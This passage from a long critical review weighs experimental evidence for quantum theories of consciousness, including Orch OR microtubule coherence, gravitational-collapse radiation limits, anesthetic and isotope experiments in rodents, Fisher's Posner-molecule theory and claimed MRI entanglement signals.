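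The other objection is that the formula holds only if decoherence is faster than the system's own motion, which would not be true if decoherence took 10⁻⁵ seconds. That is correct, but it counts against the reply's own figures, which come from essentially the same formula.

Hagan and his coauthors also suggested that the cell's energy supply could keep microtubules coherent, as pumping energy into a laser keeps its light coherent. But a laser beam is a steady wave that behaves almost classically, and pumping does not preserve a superposition of two different arrangements of matter.

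A measurement would be better than any of these estimates. According to Mapping Ignorance, Hameroff and Penrose point to Bandyopadhyay's experiments on single microtubules, which found apparent quantum coherence lasting up to 100 microseconds. Even if the resonances in those experiments are quantum effects, 100 microseconds is only 1/250 of 25 milliseconds.

### Light in isolated microtubules

Other groups have looked for quantum effects with light. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Effects of Anesthetic Molecules on Quantum Vibrations in Microtubules* describes the most direct attempt, project 0530, which the foundation funded with $230,000 in 2021. Tuszynski and Hameroff planned two sets of experiments. The first would use a laser to create delocalized quantum states in microtubules and test how anesthetics affected them. The second would look for delayed luminescence, light that a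 material emits well after illumination stops, and measure the decoherence times of electronic excitations.

The team registered its protocol and predictions with the Open Science Framework, a public archive, so that others could compare the plan with the results. A University of Arizona publication list (2022) dates what appears to be this registration to August 14, 2022, eight days before the first results came out as a preprint, though that may only be the date of a later update. The date matters because a prediction has to be filed before the data are in.

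The laser experiments led to a full paper, *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (Kalra, Benny and colleagues, 2023). The team worked in Gregory Scholes's laboratory at Princeton, and Hameroff and Penrose were among the coauthors. They used tryptophan, one of the amino acids with electron rings. Tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it a few nanoseconds later, but it can also pass the energy to a neighboring ring. To some of the tubulins, the team attached a dye that takes up this energy and cuts the tryptophan's glow short. The more the glow shortened as they added dye, the farther the energy must have traveled to reach it.

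The energy traveled 6.6 nanometers in microtubules, a little less than the width of one tubulin, and 4 nanometers in free tubulin. The team also simulated 3,000 journeys using the standard theory of energy hopping between molecules, and got only 1.5 nanometers. Scholes told Musser (2024), in *The quantum mind*, that the discrepancy was "likely some kind of quantum resonance". A more ordinary explanation, also given in the paper, is that some rings are so close that their electron clouds overlap, which would make hopping faster than the standard theory allows. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations because the analysis treats the energy's movement as diffusion, a random walk from ring to ring.

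The anesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometers. Orch OR predicts a reduction, but this one was small. Microtubules with 14 rows of tubulin instead of the usual 13 had a distance of 6.1 nanometers, a difference the team called negligible. Computer models suggested that both anesthetics bind weakly to 16 sites on tubulin, with no preference for any of them. Kalra and colleagues concluded that the drugs probably changed how strongly the protein screens electric forces between the rings. That would be an ordinary chemical effect, so the results are not much more likely if Orch OR is true than if it is false.

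The delayed luminescence experiments were done in Aristide Dogariu's laboratory at the University of Central Florida. According to Hameroff, tubulin re-emitted half the light from a blue pulse after hundreds of milliseconds, and microtubules after more than a second. Etomidate and isoflurane shortened the delay, but a chemically related seizure drug that isn't an anesthetic did not. This control makes the experiment potentially more informative than the one at Princeton. But no paper with the full data seems to have appeared, so outsiders can't check the sample sizes or effect size.

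The Templeton World Charity Foundation sums up the project by saying that anesthetics "shorten the lifetimes of these quantum states". That describes the delayed luminescence at most, because the drugs at Princeton shortened a distance rather than a lifetime.

Hameroff attributes the delayed emission to superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light together. But superradiance speeds up emission. Emission slows in subradiance, when the molecules' emissions cancel one another. Tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet light, not blue, so something else in the sample may have absorbed the blue pulse. Delayed emission also doesn't require a long-lived superposition, since glow-in-the-dark paint stores light for hours without one.

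The evidence for superradiance itself is better. *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) modeled structures with up to 100,000 tryptophans. Without disorder, the brightest shared states emitted hundreds to thousands of times faster than a single tryptophan, but heat suppressed most of this advantage. In a bundle of microtubules at room temperature, increasing the number of tryptophans tenfold raised the predicted quantum yield, the share of absorbed photons that the material re-emits, by only about 1 percent.

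The team then measured the yield in solution. At a wavelength of 280 nanometers, it was 10.6 percent for tubulin and 17.6 percent for microtubules. At 295 nanometers, where only tryptophan absorbs, it was 10.9 ± 1.3 and 14.7 ± 1.6 percent. Babcock and colleagues regard the higher yield in microtubules as confirmation of their model, though only qualitative. The model had also predicted a slightly higher yield for tubulin than for free tryptophan, but the measured yield was lower. The microtubule values depend on a correction for scattered light.

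A higher yield could mean that microtubules emit light faster, as in superradiance, or that they lose less energy as heat. Babcock and colleagues consider less heat loss unlikely, because heat loss seemed to increase when tryptophan was part of tubulin. Measuring how long the glow lasts would help distinguish the two explanations, since faster emission shortens it and less heat loss lengthens it. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes repeating the yield measurements with isoflurane, propofol and xenon, and also measuring how long the glow lasts. By its own criterion, finding no change at clinical doses would falsify the idea that anesthetics disrupt superradiance.

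### Why an optical effect is not yet the right superposition

Even a clear demonstration of superradiance would fall far short of showing the collapse that Orch OR proposes. An excitation shared among 10,000 tryptophans is a real quantum state, but it would displace too few nuclei. Babcock and colleagues model one excitation at a time, so only one tryptophan is excited in each branch of the superposition, and at most the nuclei of a few dozen atoms would shift. Orch OR requires about 4 × 10¹⁴ displaced nuclei for a 25-millisecond event. By Penrose's formula, the shared excitation would take on the order of ten thousand years to collapse, but it disappears within nanoseconds.

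An excitation can also last longer than its coherence. It can persist for several nanoseconds while hopping at random between rings, losing any superposition at each hop. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, overlook this when they take an optical lifetime of 10⁻⁸ seconds as evidence that microtubules stay coherent for 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds. Gassab and colleagues point out that an excitation can have some probability of being at either of two tryptophans without being in a superposition of both. Interference between light from separate stretches of a microtubule would be direct evidence of coherence, and they suggest looking for it, as physicists have done with a plastic called polyacetylene.

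Simulations suggest that the coherence is brief. *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) follows the flow of quantum information between tubulins over picoseconds, and a picosecond is 25 billion times shorter than an Orch OR event.

The light would also need a source. An ultraviolet photon at 280 nanometers has more than 150 times the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature, so heat almost never produces one. Babcock and colleagues suggest that chemical reactions involving oxygen produce such photons in cells, but they acknowledge that the link between these faint emissions and tryptophan networks is far from clear. Kalra and colleagues think living things are unlikely to use tubulin's light-harvesting properties at all.

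Ma and Wang also mention recent experiments in which Bandyopadhyay's group changed the firing of cultured neurons by driving their microtubules at resonant frequencies. If other laboratories confirm this, it would support the claim that microtubules influence neurons, but it would not show that the vibrations are superpositions. Ma and Wang conclude that the mass and duration that Penrose's collapse requires remain "highly uncertain" in neurons.

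### The search for radiation under Gran Sasso

Physicists can test gravitational collapse without studying the brain. Diósi, unlike Penrose, described a mechanism for it. In his model, random gravitational noise constantly nudges every particle, which gradually destroys superpositions. Because accelerated charges radiate, the protons and electrons in any lump of matter should also emit faint X-rays and gamma rays. Experimenters can look for this radiation without preparing a superposition.

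The predicted brightness of the glow depends on a length R₀, over which the model spreads out each particle's mass. The radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, so a smaller R₀ means more radiation. In the simplest version, R₀ is fixed at the spread of a nucleus's own quantum state, which is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters for germanium nuclei in a cold crystal.

Sandro Donadi and colleagues tested this in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021). They placed a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where 1,400 meters of rock block most cosmic rays, and counted photons with energies between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts. Ordinary radioactivity explained most of them. The rest set an upper limit on any radiation from collapse, so R₀ must be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters, more than ten times the predicted value. Because the radiation is inversely proportional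 to the cube of R₀, the predicted amount would have been over a thousand times the limit. This excluded the version without an adjustable length. Diósi's model can still work with a larger R₀, but then the length is arbitrary.

Foster's *Can We Feel What It's Like to Be Quantum?* (2022) reported on the underground experiments as tests of the link between consciousness and collapse. In *At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation and the Orch OR consciousness theory* (2022), Maaneli Derakhshani and colleagues, including Diósi, concluded from these experiments that Orch OR is highly implausible if it relies on the simplest kind of gravitational collapse.

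A rough calculation shows why. If a nucleus of mass m moves by a distance s much smaller than R₀, its gravitational self-energy is about

E ≈ Gm²s² / (2R₀³)

With the smallest R₀ that the experiment allows and the shift of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ meters in the 2014 version of Orch OR, a 25-millisecond event would need around 10²⁴ tubulins, but the whole brain has only about 10²⁰. The older version, with its larger shift, would need about 10¹⁵. A brain has that many, but every tubulin in a million neurons would have to share one quantum state.

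Penrose replies that his version does not predict the radiation. He has never proposed a noise that nudges particles, only a reason for the collapse and an average time for it. Gassab and colleagues accept this and describe his model as still plausible after the experiment. The reply is fair, since Penrose did not change his formula to escape the result. But his version is much harder to test than a model that describes how collapse happens, which a germanium detector can refute. Refuting his would require keeping a heavy superposition isolated for the predicted collapse time.

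It is also doubtful that collapse can happen without producing radiation. *Collapse Dynamics Are Diffusive* (Donadi et al., 2023) proves that any process that collapses quantum states in space must change either the average momentum of particles or the spread of their momentum, if the process works the same way everywhere and cannot send signals faster than light. Charged particles that gain momentum at random should radiate, though the theorem doesn't specify how much. Penrose could reject one of the theorem's assumptions, but he would then have to say which one and what replaces it in his model.

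Musser notes that experiments of this kind may never rule out objective collapse altogether, because the models are so adjustable. Even if physicists detected gravitational collapse, they would have no evidence of superpositions in microtubules.

### Could a quantum mind copy its model of the world?

A recent objection to quantum theories of consciousness needs no measurement. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that to make decisions, a system must build a model of its surroundings, use it to predict the results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. Someone choosing between walking and taking the bus, for example, imagines the same rainy morning twice, once for each choice. Each scenario needs its own copy of the model.

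Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and the proof is short. Suppose a device copies the states |0⟩ and |1⟩ perfectly, turning them into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum states evolve linearly, so if the device receives a superposition, it does this:

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ → a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩

The result is an entangled pair, and neither member is in the original state. Imperfect copies are possible, but the best device that makes two copies of an unknown qubit reaches a fidelity of only 5/6, where 1 is perfect and a random guess averages 1/2. As the number of copies grows, the fidelity falls toward 2/3.

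Adlam and colleagues then show that even with any number of perfect copies, no linear process could compare the imagined outcomes and reliably carry out the best action. They tested four small quantum circuits on 26 different states, and on average the circuits reached the target with a fidelity of about 2/3.

The problem disappears if every state the system has to copy is either |0⟩ or |1⟩, never a superposition of the two, because the device above copies those two states perfectly. Decoherence creates roughly this situation, which is why ordinary brains and computers can copy information freely.

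Adlam and colleagues say the argument refutes Orch OR if deliberation takes place inside the quantum state and the microtubules contain no record of which alternatives the incoming information comes in. If they do contain such a record, the quantum circuit might only turn definite states into other definite states, in which case it would be doing classical computing and the quantum part would be redundant. Or it might create real superpositions, in which case Orch OR has to explain how a coherent system stores the information about which alternatives to expect.

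Orch OR seems able to meet this last demand. Synapses deliver definite signals, and the dipoles in a microtubule point one way or the other along a fixed lattice, so the structure determines the two alternatives. A known set of alternatives does not make quantum computing redundant, because engineered quantum computers also start from definite states and end with definite results, and they gain their advantage from the superpositions in between. The theorem also covers only systems without collapse, and in Orch OR a collapse leaves definite tubulin states, which neurons could copy, up to 40 times a second.

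The argument is more troublesome for Orch OR if decisions are classical and only experience is quantum. People remember their experiences and act on them, so information about those experiences has to reach the classical part of the brain. Adlam and colleagues object that the tubulin states left by a collapse can't carry all of this information, because in Orch OR the experience is the collapse event, and different events could leave the same states behind. Hameroff and Penrose could reply that each experience leaves a distinct pattern. If two experiences left the same pattern, they could differ without affecting what the person later remembers, says or does, and no experiment that relies on reports could detect the difference.

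## Anesthetic and isotope tests of quantum theories

Nobody can yet look for collapsing superpositions in a living brain, so several groups have tried indirect tests. They alter something a quantum theory treats as important, such as the state of the microtubules or the spin of an atomic nucleus, and see whether this makes an animal harder to anesthetize or changes its behavior.

### What anesthetics can reveal

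Anesthetics reversibly remove consciousness while sparing many other brain functions. A theory of what consciousness depends on should therefore predict what an anesthetic must act on and which other drugs would block or strengthen its effect.

Supporters of Orch OR often start from the Meyer–Overton correlation, the finding that anesthetics that dissolve better in olive oil are more potent. Because this holds for chemically very different molecules, they may all act at the same kind of oily site. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) places the site in tubulin, among the electron rings. But cell membranes and ion channels have oily regions too. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (2026) also cites the neuroscientists Bernard Baars and David Edelman, who object that microtubules are found in plant cells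 and in brain regions that have little to do with consciousness.

According to Ma and Wang, Orch OR predicts that drugs that stabilize microtubules should delay or weaken anesthesia. But in Orch OR, an anesthetic dampens oscillating dipoles inside tubulin, whereas a stabilizing drug keeps the tubulins from separating. The theory's equations don't connect these two effects, so the prediction also requires assuming that a more stable microtubule has more stable quantum states.

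### A delay in rats and the opposite effect in mice

Khan, Huang and colleagues tested the prediction in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), working in Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College. Epothilone B is a cancer drug that stabilizes microtubules and enters the brain easily. The team placed eight male rats, one at a time, in a chamber with 4 percent of the anesthetic gas isoflurane. They turned each rat on its back and recorded when it could no longer get all four paws on the ground within 30 seconds. After control sessions, each rat received 0.75 milligrams of epothilone B per kilogram of body weight, and testing continued for up to 22 days. Two of the rats got a second dose.

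After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the righting reflex, and seven of the eight were slower. The p-value was 0.0016. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread of the data, was 1.9, and statisticians usually call anything above 0.8 large.

The people timing the rats didn't know which injections contained epothilone, so their expectations probably don't explain the result. The order of the sessions might, because every rat had its control sessions first, and rats can become tolerant to isoflurane when they breathe it repeatedly. Khan and colleagues tried to estimate this effect. During the control period, the rats lost the reflex slightly sooner from one session to the next, which suggests no tolerance. But the later sessions were closer together, so the team also made what they call their most conservative estimate, using only control sessions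 two days apart. In those sessions, the time to lose the reflex increased by 2.5 seconds per day, which would account for about 40 of the 69 seconds over 16 days.

It isn't conservative enough. The team also anesthetized four other rats repeatedly without giving them any epothilone. Over about 70 days, these rats slowed by 69 seconds too. After a 41-day break, their times rose by 4.5 seconds per day, the same rate as in the treated rats after epothilone. Over 16 days, that would add 72 seconds, more than the whole effect. The comparison is imperfect because the four rats were older and much heavier, and one analysis of their earlier sessions suggested a decrease of 11.5 seconds per day. Because these estimates differ so much, we can't tell how much of the delay epothilone caused. A group of rats given only the solvent on the same schedule would have been a much better control.

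A year later, Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, reported an experiment that did have such groups. They randomly assigned male mice to a drug or to saline, treated them for two to five weeks, and tested them about a day after the last injection. They raised the isoflurane from 0.4 to 1.4 percent in steps of 0.1, waiting 15 minutes at each, instead of timing the mice at one high concentration. This gave the EC50, the concentration at which half the mice lose the reflex. A lower EC50 means the mice are more sensitive.

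| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Enters the brain | Treatment | EC50, drug against saline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilizes | Yes | 2 mg/kg daily for 2 weeks | 0.75 against 0.97 |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilizes | Poorly | 20 mg/kg three times a week for 4 weeks | 1.05 against 0.98 |
| Vinblastine | Breaks down | Poorly | 0.2 mg/kg daily for 5 weeks | 0.74 against 0.98 |
| Morphine | Indirect | Yes | 10 mg/kg daily for 2 weeks | 1.16 against 0.97 |

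Each group had 11 or 12 mice. Epothilone D, a microtubule stabilizer closely related to epothilone B, made the mice more sensitive to isoflurane, contrary to the prediction. Vinblastine, which destabilizes microtubules, had almost the same effect. Paclitaxel, another stabilizer, made the mice slightly more resistant. Whether a drug stabilizes microtubules therefore does not predict whether it raises or lowers sensitivity to isoflurane.

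Both results could be correct, because the experiments differed in dose, species and measurement. The mice received 28 milligrams of epothilone per kilogram in total, and most of the rats received 0.75. A small dose may protect microtubules while a large one disrupts the neuron in other ways, and rats and mice may respond differently. At a fixed 4 percent, the time to lose the reflex depends partly on how quickly the animal breathes in the gas, whereas 15-minute steps give the gas time to reach the brain. In the mouse experiment, the controls received plain saline without the ethanol or other solvents in the drug injections, and epothilone D changed the acidity and carbon dioxide levels of the animals' blood, which could itself affect anesthesia. Despite these flaws, the mouse experiment deserves more weight than the rat experiment because it used random assignment and parallel controls.

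Supporters of Orch OR have cited the study as support. Ma and Wang write that it "broadly replicated" the rat result, but it did not do so for the drug that matters most. *Conscious active inference II*, a review from Wiest's laboratory, says more carefully that it "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane. That is true, but if both more and less sensitivity count as confirmation, the theory no longer makes the prediction that made the test worthwhile.

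### What the rat result is worth as evidence

Khan and colleagues conclude that isoflurane causes unconsciousness partly by binding to microtubules. This wouldn't follow even if epothilone caused the whole delay, because two drugs can interact without sharing a target. Morphine made the mice more resistant to isoflurane than any microtubule drug did, and its main targets are opioid receptors, although it also changes some microtubule proteins. Epothilone could change how neurons work, and so how easily isoflurane silences them, even if isoflurane doesn't act on microtubules.

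Khan and colleagues cite other evidence for microtubules as a target of anesthetics. In an experiment on tadpoles, drugs that stabilize microtubules interacted with a different kind of anesthetic. In a study of breast cancer patients, those treated with taxanes, the drug family that includes paclitaxel, had a stronger blood pressure response to the surgeon's first cut and needed more opioids than other patients. But their heart rate and the amount of anesthetic they received did not differ significantly.

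Even if isoflurane does act on microtubules, the effect could have a non-quantum explanation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that an anesthetic could weaken synaptic signals and reduce overall brain activity by disrupting transport along microtubules. They consider this less likely because other proteins seem to account for isoflurane's effect on synapses, including syntaxin 1A, which helps release neurotransmitters, and mitochondrial proteins that supply the cell with energy. But if isoflurane can silence synapses without acting on microtubules, it can presumably cause unconsciousness that way too.

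In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) makes a broader case for the quantum interpretation by combining the anesthetic results with the optical experiments on isolated microtubules and a claim that brain scans have detected entanglement. He also argues that a collective quantum state would solve the binding problem, the puzzle of how features the brain processes in separate places, such as color and sound, form one experience. Khan and colleagues argue that the rat experiment was a harder test for microtubule theories than for conventional ones, because conventional theories make no prediction about microtubules.

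That last argument concerns only what a failure would have shown. How much a success supports Orch OR depends on how probable it was anyway. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that epothilone would delay anesthesia with probability 0.8 if Orch OR is true and 0.5 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then

LR = 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6

For someone who gave Orch OR a probability of 1 percent beforehand, the odds go from 1:99 to 1.6:99, and the probability rises to

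1.6 / (1.6 + 99) ≈ 1.6%

This assumes that epothilone caused the delay. Doubts about tolerance bring the ratio closer to 1. Replications couldn't raise it above 1.6, because they would only make it more certain that the drug delays anesthesia, and complete certainty about that would give a ratio of 1.6. If Orch OR guaranteed a delay, the ratio would still be only 2. The mouse result, greater sensitivity after epothilone D, can be included too. If it had a probability of 0.1 under Orch OR and 0.3 otherwise (also invented figures), the two experiments together would lower the probability of Orch OR from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

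Both experiments provide only weak evidence on the dependence claim, because they changed the microtubules without holding other brain activity fixed. Neither team measured a quantum state, so the experiments provide no evidence on the presence claim. Khan and colleagues suggest a better experiment, which would test whether spectroscopic signals from microtubules in living animals shrink or shift under anesthesia.

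### Xenon with and without nuclear spin

Isotope tests are easier to interpret than drug tests. Two isotopes of an element differ only in their number of neutrons, so their chemistry is almost identical, but they have different masses and often different nuclear spins. Spin is a quantum property that makes some nuclei tiny magnets. If swapping one isotope for another changes how an animal responds, the change has only a few possible causes. A drug like epothilone alters the shape and behavior of a protein that neurons use for many purposes, so its effects have more possible causes.

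Xenon is particularly suitable because it is an anesthetic gas that hardly reacts with anything, and some of its isotopes have nuclear spin while others have none. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), Li, Lu and colleagues divided 80 male mice among four isotopes. Because xenon is a weak anesthetic, they added 0.5 percent isoflurane and measured the ED50, the concentration of xenon at which half the mice lost the righting reflex. They then used the potency of isoflurane alone to calculate what xenon's ED50 would be without isoflurane.

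| Isotope | Nuclear spin | ED50 with isoflurane (%) | Calculated ED50 alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4 | 70 ± 4 |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5 | 72 ± 5 |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5 | 99 ± 5 |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7 | 105 ± 7 |

The isotopes with spin were about 30 percent less potent. Mass can hardly explain the difference, since xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1 percent. Polarizability, the ease with which an electric field distorts an atom's electron cloud, can't explain it either, because it is the same for all four isotopes. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, also rule out the slight differences in nuclear size, which change the atom's volume by at most one part in ten thousand.

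The figures are less precise than they look. The calculated values are about four and a half times the measured ones, which implies that isoflurane provided nearly four fifths of the anesthetic effect. Multiplying a measurement by four and a half should multiply its uncertainty too, but the ± figures are unchanged. If they are standard errors, the measured difference between isotopes with and without spin is only about 1.3 times its own standard error, and chance could easily explain it. If they describe the spread among individual mice, the evidence for a difference is much stronger. Isoflurane also complicates the result because, as Wang and Ozturk point out, it competes with xenon for the same site on the NMDA receptor, a protein that excites neurons.

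Li, Lu and colleagues propose that xenon with nuclear spin takes part in conscious processing and so partly counteracts its own anesthetic effect, but they give no mechanism. None of Hameroff's twenty predictions from 1998 mentions nuclear spin. He has since suggested that it could promote entanglement between electrons, but Orch OR would also have been compatible with nuclear spin making xenon a stronger anesthetic or making no difference.

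Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021) give a more detailed explanation in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*. A radical is a molecule with an unpaired electron. When a chemical reaction creates two radicals together, the spins of their unpaired electrons can start out entangled and pointing in opposite directions, which is called a singlet state. Nearby magnetic nuclei then make the pair oscillate between the singlet state and a triplet state, in which the spins are parallel. The two states lead to different chemical products, so a nucleus can change the outcome of the reaction even though its magnetic energy is tiny compared with thermal energy. Some biologists think birds sense the Earth's magnetic field through radical pairs.

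Smith and colleagues suppose that such a pair forms in the NMDA receptor, with one electron on a tryptophan and the other on superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen. The energy of the spins is

H = ω(S_Az + S_Bz) + a₁ S_A·I₁ + a₂ S_B·I₂

S_A and S_B are the spins of the two electrons. The first term is the effect of the Earth's magnetic field. The second couples the superoxide's electron to the xenon nucleus, whose spin is I₁, and the third couples the other electron to a nitrogen nucleus in the tryptophan. For xenon-132, I₁ is zero, so the second term disappears. For each isotope, the team calculated how often pairs react from the singlet state, and assumed that anesthetic potency is proportional to this number. For some values of the reaction speed, coherence time and coupling strength, the model reproduces the potencies in mice.

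But they chose those values to fit the result, so the agreement is weak evidence for the model. Wang and Ozturk object that nobody has found radical pairs at the sites where anesthetics bind, and that no known pathway leads from a small change in reaction products to unconsciousness. Superoxide is also a poor partner in a radical pair because, in liquid, its electron loses spin coherence within nanoseconds unless something holds the molecule in place, as Mouhamed, Al-Khalili and Sacchi (2026) note in *Lithium isotope effects and magnetic interactions in flavin–ascorbyl radical pairs*. Some of Smith and colleagues' calculations assume that coherence lasts 200 nanoseconds.

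Wang and Ozturk propose an explanation that involves neither consciousness nor long-lived coherence. Proteins are chiral, meaning that they differ from their mirror images as a left hand does from a right. Chiral molecules let electrons of one spin through more easily than the other, and Wang and Ozturk suggest that they also filter xenon nuclei by spin. In their model, this filtering lowers the concentration of isotopes with spin at the site where xenon acts, which raises their ED50 by about 50 percent. However, the model assumes a filtering energy for nuclei of 50 thousandths of an electronvolt, a figure they take from experiments on electrons. Below 20 thousandths, the difference in potency vanishes from the model. The coupling that Smith and colleagues calculated between a xenon nucleus and a nearby electron is more than 100,000 times smaller than the assumed energy.

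Researchers should repeat the mouse experiment before choosing between these explanations. No independent replication seems to have appeared in the eight years since. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024) qualifies the difference in potency with "if confirmed", and in May 2026 Wang and Ozturk still wrote that every interpretation, including theirs, depends on whether the result is reproducible. They also propose testing purified isotopes on NMDA receptors outside the brain. If the receptors themselves responded less to xenon with spin, there would be no need to suppose that the gas takes part in consciousness.

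If the result is real, it is closer to a test of the dependence claim than either epothilone experiment, because the experimenters changed almost nothing but spin. But it would show that anesthesia depends on nuclear spin, whereas Orch OR is mainly about electrons in tubulin.

### Lithium and Matthew Fisher's theory

The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a quantum theory based on nuclear spin. He looked for something in the brain that could stay coherent much longer than electrons, and settled on the phosphorus nucleus. Its spin is 1/2, the smallest value above zero, so it is unaffected by the electric fields that disturb nuclei with higher spin. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (Adams and Petruccione, 2025) describes the proposed steps. An enzyme splits pyrophosphate, a by-product of the cell's energy supply, into two phosphates whose phosphorus spins are entangled. The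 phosphates join with calcium to form Posner molecules, clusters of nine calcium ions and six phosphates. Calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin, so they shield the phosphorus from magnetic disturbance. Neurons take up the clusters, and the spins influence which clusters bind to each other. Bound clusters then break apart and release calcium, which triggers transmitter release at synapses. If entangled clusters are in different neurons, those neurons should tend to fire together.

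The theory needs no microtubules and no gravitational collapse. It is mainly a theory of how spins influence neurons, and it explains less about why this influence should involve experience. Its weakest point has been the coherence time. Fisher estimated up to 21 days. A later calculation gave a little over half an hour, and a more recent one found that entanglement between two clusters decays in less than a second. That may still be long enough for a nerve signal, which takes milliseconds, but the phosphates also have to form clusters and enter different neurons before the entanglement decays. Other simulations suggest that real Posner molecules may lack the symmetry the theory requires.

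Lithium provides an indirect test of Fisher's theory. Doctors prescribe it for bipolar disorder, and its two stable isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7, have spins of 1 and 3/2. A lithium ion could replace the calcium at the center of a Posner molecule, where its spin would disturb the phosphorus. *Entanglement and coherence in pure and doped Posner molecules* (2023) models this process for both isotopes. The first evidence came from a 1986 experiment, described in *A New Spin on Neural Processing* (2016), in which mother rats fed lithium-7 were sluggish and neglected their usual maternal behavior, while those fed lithium-6 were very active and alert. Because Fisher proposed his theory later, this result supports it less than a successful prediction would have.

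More recent results are mixed. Delacour, Deline and colleagues (2025), in *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity*, review an experiment in which lithium-6 reduced ketamine-induced hyperactivity in rats but lithium-7 did not. But the isotopes had the same effect on sodium channels and on the two enzymes that pharmacologists most often suspect are lithium's targets, and neither accumulated more than the other in cultured neurons. *Effects of lithium isotopes on sodium/lithium co-transport and calcium efflux* (2024) found no difference between the isotopes in experiments on a mitochondrial protein that exchanges sodium or lithium for calcium.

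The best support for Fisher's mechanism comes from *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution* (Deline, Straub and colleagues, 2023). Mitochondria store calcium as calcium phosphate, which probably consists of Posner clusters. In mitochondria from mouse brains, lithium-6 and lithium-7 both increased how much calcium could be stored, and lithium-7 increased it more. Fisher is a coauthor, and Deline and colleagues disclose that he holds a patent on isotope-modified lithium for treating mental illness. His financial interest is a good reason for other laboratories to repeat the experiment.

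When Delacour and colleagues wrote their review, it was not known whether these differences affect neurons. Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2025), in *Giant and Opposite Lithium Isotope Effects on Rat Hippocampus Synaptic Activity*, recorded from slices of rat brain and found that the isotopes had large and opposite effects on synaptic transmission. Using slices avoids many of the difficulties of interpreting animal behavior. If other groups confirm the result, it will be good evidence that some property of the lithium nucleus influences neurons.

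It is less clear that spin causes the difference between the lithium isotopes. Lithium-7 is about a sixth heavier than lithium-6, a far greater difference than between the xenon isotopes, and mass affects how fast ions move and react. Mouhamed and colleagues think spin is more likely because the isotopes had opposite effects and the response to lithium-6 began quickly. That is reasonable, since a difference in mass should make one isotope act somewhat more strongly than the other, not in the opposite direction. But lithium has no stable isotope without spin, so experimenters can't include the control that made the xenon experiment so attractive. A magnetic field might help separate the two explanations, because it can alter what spins do but has almost no effect on the consequences of mass.

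A confirmed spin effect would support the influence claim, but it would be only indirect evidence of entanglement between neurons, the boldest part of Fisher's theory. Lithium's spin could change a single cluster, or a radical pair such as the one Mouhamed and colleagues model with vitamin C, without any such entanglement. A more direct test would be to see whether two groups of neurons with no ordinary connection release calcium together after receiving clusters made from the same split pyrophosphates.

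### Entanglement in a brain scanner?

Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported in 2022 that they had detected signs of entanglement in living human brains. They used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which records signals from the nuclear spins of hydrogen, mostly in water. Their unusual scanning sequence was meant to suppress the ordinary signal and leave only the signal from entangled spins. They saw a rhythmic signal resembling the small EEG response that follows each heartbeat. According to Khan and colleagues, this signal differed between sleep and waking, and in a later experiment it correlated with short-term memory.

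Kerskens and López Pérez argued that if some brain process entangles the water's spins, then that process must itself be non-classical. They did not claim that consciousness resides in the water. Physicists have proposed the same reasoning for gravity, since two masses could not become entangled through gravity alone if gravity were purely classical. Experimenters testing this have to exclude every other force between the masses. But hydrogen nuclei in water are magnets and act on one another directly, so they could become entangled without an unknown brain process.

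The signal may not come from entanglement. In a 3-tesla hospital scanner, heat keeps the spins so disordered that among a million hydrogen nuclei, only about ten more point along the field than against it. Sequences of this kind can also pick up the ordinary magnetic field that huge numbers of these nuclei produce together. The heartbeat could also contribute to the signal, because each beat pushes blood into the brain and moves the tissue slightly, and MRI is sensitive to both. Heart rate and blood flow change in sleep as well. An earlier version of the work, *Experimental evidence of non-classical brain functions* (2018), excluded the fluid around the brain and the edges of the tissue from its analysis, which should reduce some of these effects. But the researchers also inspected the recordings by eye and removed irregularities by hand, which could introduce bias unless they fixed the rules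 in advance.

Warren challenged the entanglement interpretation in 2023, and Kerskens and López Pérez defended it. Khan and colleagues correctly note that Warren did not offer a classical explanation of the signal, but the lack of one does not show that the signal is quantum. Those who infer entanglement need to show that no classical process would produce the same signal, for example by running the sequence on a water-filled model of the head with artificial pulses.

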